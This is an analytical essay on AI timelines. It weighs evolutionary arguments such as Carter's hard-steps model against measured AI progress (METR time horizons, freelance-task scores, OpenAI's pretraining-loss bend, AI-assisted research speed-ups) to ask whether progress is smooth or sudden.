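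The long period without technology before humans is more informative. If animals as clever as crows typically took about ten million years to develop technology, we would have to explain why none did so earlier. But we don't know how long such animals have existed or how many had limbs suited to making things.

Mills and colleagues mention that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among hominins. Neanderthals may be a second case, but if they and modern humans inherited their abilities from a common ancestor, the two count as a single origin.

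### The hard steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the timing of human evolution is also evidence. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence usually takes to evolve should be close to a star's lifetime, so he thought it was probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck.

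Carter argued that the luck lay in a few hard steps, each essential for intelligent observers and each unlikely in the time available. His first suggestions were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". The second would be a rare innovation of the kind Zhu asked about. He later revised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). According to Mills and colleagues, the most popular candidates are now the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

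The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks by trial and error. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks, and the hardest would normally take 100 hours. You will almost certainly fail. But in the rare cases where you succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time, whether it would normally take one hour or a million years, and about that much time is left over at the end. We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from how much time Earth has left, but not how hard each one was.

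In the model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has 1.1 billion left, humans arrived 80% of the way through. Among planets that produce intelligent life, the share that do so at least this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 33% for five hard steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty, so a large number of hard steps is unlikely.

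The same reasoning limits how many hard steps could have come after the split from chimpanzees. Suppose there were five hard steps in total and the last one completed the human brain. The other four could have fallen anywhere in the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that one of them also fell in the last 6 million years is about 4 × 6/4,400, or 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was at most one hard step after the split. This rules out a long series of unlikely steps between apes and humans, but the rare-innovation view may require only one.

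Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They argue that humans came late because Earth could not support them earlier. People need at least 53% to 59% of the oxygen in today's sea-level air to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history. An innovation can also look unique because all other examples died out long ago, or because the first organisms to evolve it kept others from doing so.

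Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. Their five candidates are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, as the model predicts. Oxygen also can't explain the timing of the first two, so they have to suggest other causes, such as ocean temperature.

If they are right about oxygen, however, Carter's formula gives a different result for the period that matters most to AI. Humans could have lived on Earth for the past 0.4 billion years and could do so for about another billion, so they arrived 29% of the way through that period. The chance of arriving this early is 29% if there was one hard step after the oxygen rose, 8% if there were two and 2% if there were three. This favours few or no hard steps among animals with complex brains.

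### How far to move a timeline

None of this evidence rules out a single rare innovation between apes and humans. Even if there was one, it might not delay AI, because engineers can study what evolution produced by chance. If the innovation was language, as Zhu suggested, language models learned it from human text, so developers never had to invent it. But an easy path from apes to humans would not guarantee that human-level AI arrives early, because something that evolved easily may still be hard to engineer.

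Forecasters can now also measure what AI does instead of inferring it from brains. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates capabilities directly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* begins with AI revenue and a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Cotra now works at METR and uses its measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Forecasting is still difficult even with these measurements. In March 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

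A made-up example shows how much the older question should still count. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that AI lacks some essential human innovation, and thinks finding it would delay AGI by 15 years. This adds 7.5 years to the expected date of AGI. If AI's record so far is five times as likely when no such innovation is missing, the probability that one is missing falls to one in six, and the expected delay falls to 2.5 years. A forecaster who thinks the record is equally likely either way should keep the expected delay at 7.5 years.

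Steven Byrnes, who believes that language models lack the brain's way of learning, is closer to the second position. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he put AGI at "probably 5–25 years" away. As an example of what AI could not do, he described writing a business plan, founding a company and building it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, with no human help. If systems built with present methods manage that, the case for a missing innovation will be very weak. Forecasters should take human uniqueness more seriously if these systems fail at such projects for years while their computing power keeps growing.

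## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth or sudden

If AI has a threshold like the one Yudkowsky sees in human evolution, broad measures of its usefulness should at some point jump after a small change in the models. If the changing selection pressures argument is right, those measures should rise steadily, though perhaps very fast, because developers have been trying to make AI more useful all along.

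### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked first at technology in general. It found that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare, at least on measures that people care about and had already begun improving. It had verified about five such advances and knew of several other likely ones, but had not finished looking.

One reason is that a new product usually replaces something only slightly worse. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, but nearly all of them already have one. AI Impacts applies this reasoning to the argument that AI progress will jump because developers can copy a finished system cheaply. Copying could amplify a jump that had another cause, but it is hard to see how it could start one.

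There is sometimes a reason for an invention to bring sudden progress. Too little uranium produces no explosion at all, so nobody could build a slightly worse atomic bomb first and improve it. The rarity of such jumps is a reason to ask what would cause one in AI, but it can't show that no such cause exists.

Christiano proposed an economic test in *Takeoff speeds*. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At today's rate of roughly 3%, output doubles in about 23 years.

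A growth path can pass this test and still be very fast. Suppose the annual growth rate doubled every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. Output would rise 2.2-fold over the four years from 6% to 48%, so a four-year doubling would come before any one-year doubling. But the economy would have gone from ordinary growth to almost doubling annually in five years.

It is too early to apply the test. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of world output. Revenue understates AI's value to its users, but even a very large change in AI could barely show in world output. Measures of what AI systems can do should show a break sooner.

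### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR gives AI agents software tasks and records how long human experts take to complete the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon would fail about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour and most of those that take a day.

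METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks. An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. The time the horizon takes to double depends on where the trend starts:

| Trend fitted to models released | Doubling time | Progress per year, in years at the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 1 |
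| From 2023 | 131 days | 1.5 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 2.2 |

Progress has sped up, but the change looks like a steeper trend rather than a jump. Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar conclusion in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025). He had thought much larger training runs might bring eight-hour horizons by then. Instead, he found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

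The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, surprised forecasters more. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. At the long-run rate, the increase from Opus 4.5's horizon would have taken about seven and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was about five months ahead of the trend. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 66 hours would have put the model less than two years ahead of the trend, if we take the figure for Opus 4.5 as exact.

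METR updated its measure in November 2026 with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

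Equal increases in the hours of human work a task takes also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long METR's tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. A model that improves steadily would therefore pass through that range quickly, and its time horizon would appear to jump. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

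METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because it multiplies every horizon by the same amount. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

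### Jobs that people pay for

Software tasks with automatic scoring are a narrow test of usefulness. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures the share on which their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

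A pass-or-fail score can rise sixteenfold in a year even when the quality of the work improves steadily. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies from project to project along a bell curve, and the whole curve shifts by the same amount every month. If 2.5% of projects pass at the start and 41% after a year, then about 6% pass after three months, 14% after six and 26% after nine. The pass rate rises faster each quarter, although quality improves at a constant rate.

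Fable 5.2's 20-point lead could represent a few months of ordinary progress or a real jump. The index is too new to have an established trend, so nobody can say how many years of earlier progress the lead equals.

Other tests of real work have had less impressive results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If Naam is right, benchmarks exaggerate both how useful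 AI is and how quickly it is becoming more useful.

### A sharp bend in pretraining loss

The most abrupt change is in pretraining loss, which few people outside the laboratories had been able to follow. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to be useful. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations. Lower values are better for both measures.

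*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. On those lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

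We can convert this into years of earlier progress:

1. The analysis appeared on 24 November, nine months after the bend. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall by 0.117 in that time.
2. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, the same fall would have taken 5.3 years.
3. Nine months of progress were due anyway, so OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend.

How sudden the progress looks depends on which trend lines are fitted to the data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, depending on the fit, OpenAI's perplexity has recently fallen four to ten times as fast as it did before. Nine months at those rates would put OpenAI about two to seven years ahead of the earlier trend.

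By AI Impacts' definition, a gain like this is an acceleration rather than a discontinuity, because it came from several models over several months and not from a single advance. It is also smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts found to be rare. But at the same pace, OpenAI would be ten years ahead of the old trend by about October 2027. For a government that takes two years to pass a law, it might not matter whether those ten years of progress came in one step or eight.

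The size of the bend also reflects how little the loss had fallen before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. When the earlier rate is close to zero, even a modest improvement equals many years of progress at that rate.

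One fairly ordinary explanation for the bend is an overhang. The pseudonymous writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not been using. From late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.047 a year, only about twice the rate before the bend.

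Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan published on 4 December, fit this explanation. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so we can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. Even the shape of OpenAI's curve may not be entirely reliable. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

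### Different measures bend at different times

Techkoll reports that two broad measures of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in February 2026. They should have shown a break at about that time if OpenAI's models had crossed a general threshold. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes.

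In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models that had roughly the same loss, although GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not reflect this training because it happens after pretraining.

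AI progress sped up around the time that "reasoning" models such as o3 arrived, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. On the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests that developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions.

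*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread the blogger began in 2024, adds that this acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then continued along a fairly straight line.

These dates are evidence against a single threshold that raised every ability at once. The pattern looks more like a series of improvements in method, each affecting some measures and some companies first. It also fits the argument about changing selection pressures fairly well, since developers had apparently not been trying to improve the measure that didn't speed up.

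### Why beating a forecast is different from breaking a trend

Todd's review scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

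Forecasters can be badly wrong even if progress continues exactly as before. In January 2026, Cotra knew that the longest time horizon was about five hours. Each of METR's three trends gives a different figure for a year later:

| Trend | Horizon after a year, starting from 5 hours 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | about 90 hours |

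Cotra started from the slowest trend and raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had reached half that. A forecaster who had extended the trend since 2024 would not have been surprised, so the error came mostly from the choice of trend. Other forecasters may have distrusted an exponential curve and predicted that it would soon flatten.

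A trend can also break without surprising the people who know the cause. OpenAI's researchers presumably expected their loss to fall faster once they had fixed their pretraining problems.

Todd's review is therefore good evidence that people should expect AI to arrive sooner than most of them did. It is much weaker evidence about thresholds, because showing that progress was sudden requires comparing results with earlier results rather than with predictions.

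### AI that speeds up AI research

AI progress could also accelerate without a threshold if AI helps develop its successors. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models. In October, Infobae reported that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

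The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may be less sudden than it looks, because the measure, like the freelance index, counts a piece of work only once the AI is good enough to take charge of it.

A simple calculation shows how a growing share could speed up research. Suppose AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. If the share is *s*, the research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast:

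| Share of the work done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The AI doesn't cross a special threshold anywhere in this table. Each extra percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining delay, so the last few points matter far more than the first few. Human ancestors may have needed to learn from each other well enough to gain knowledge faster than they lost it. AI developers already keep what they learn, and the acceleration in this table comes from each improvement making the next one arrive sooner.

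The real speed-up seems to be larger than 1.35. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. That is possible if Claude also saves time on projects that people lead, as its share of the code suggests.

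There is little public evidence about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. AI agents were not yet good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so a similar acceleration at Anthropic need not have come from agents either.

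The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) thinks the data also show a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* redraws METR's graph and finds that it fits a single step up when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR argued against a step with no change of slope, but a step combined with a change of slope is harder to rule out with so few models.

Whether the feedback runs away depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the last. Four doublings take 41 months, and the intervals keep shrinking towards zero. If each doubling instead takes 110% as long as the last, four take 56 months and progress gradually slows. The long-run outcomes are very different, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, because they differ by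 less than three months over the first two doublings.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one reason that progress in AI training methods might slow if AI researchers could use only the computers they already had. Some new methods help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, so part of the past progress in methods depended on growing computing power. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

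AI Impacts says that a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last. It adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate the world. That rarity was a reasonable starting point before anyone had measured AI's contribution to AI research. A twofold acceleration, if AI caused it, suggests that the loop in AI research is stronger than most, but doesn't show how far it will go.

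### What a smooth curve can hide

Existing measures are becoming less able to detect a jump. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, a slightly better model and a vastly better one get almost the same score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Developers can add harder tasks, but then a change in the trend may come from the new tasks. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though many of the models were the same.

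People also tend to choose measures after seeing the results. Pachocki published the loss figures after the curve had bent, and they attracted attention because of the bend. With dozens of benchmarks and several ways to draw a line through each, people can nearly always find either a sudden change or a smooth curve. Also, nobody knows which abilities will appear at which level of loss, so an important new ability could appear suddenly during a steady fall, and a steep fall might bring nothing that users notice.

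Even perfect measurements up to December 2026 could not rule out a threshold that AI has yet to reach. Fermi's team could work out how close they were to their threshold, because the neutron level settled higher and more slowly after each step. Shrinking intervals between doublings of AI ability might give a similar warning of runaway feedback. Nobody yet knows what to measure for a threshold like the one Yudkowsky describes, where gaining one missing ability suddenly makes many others useful.
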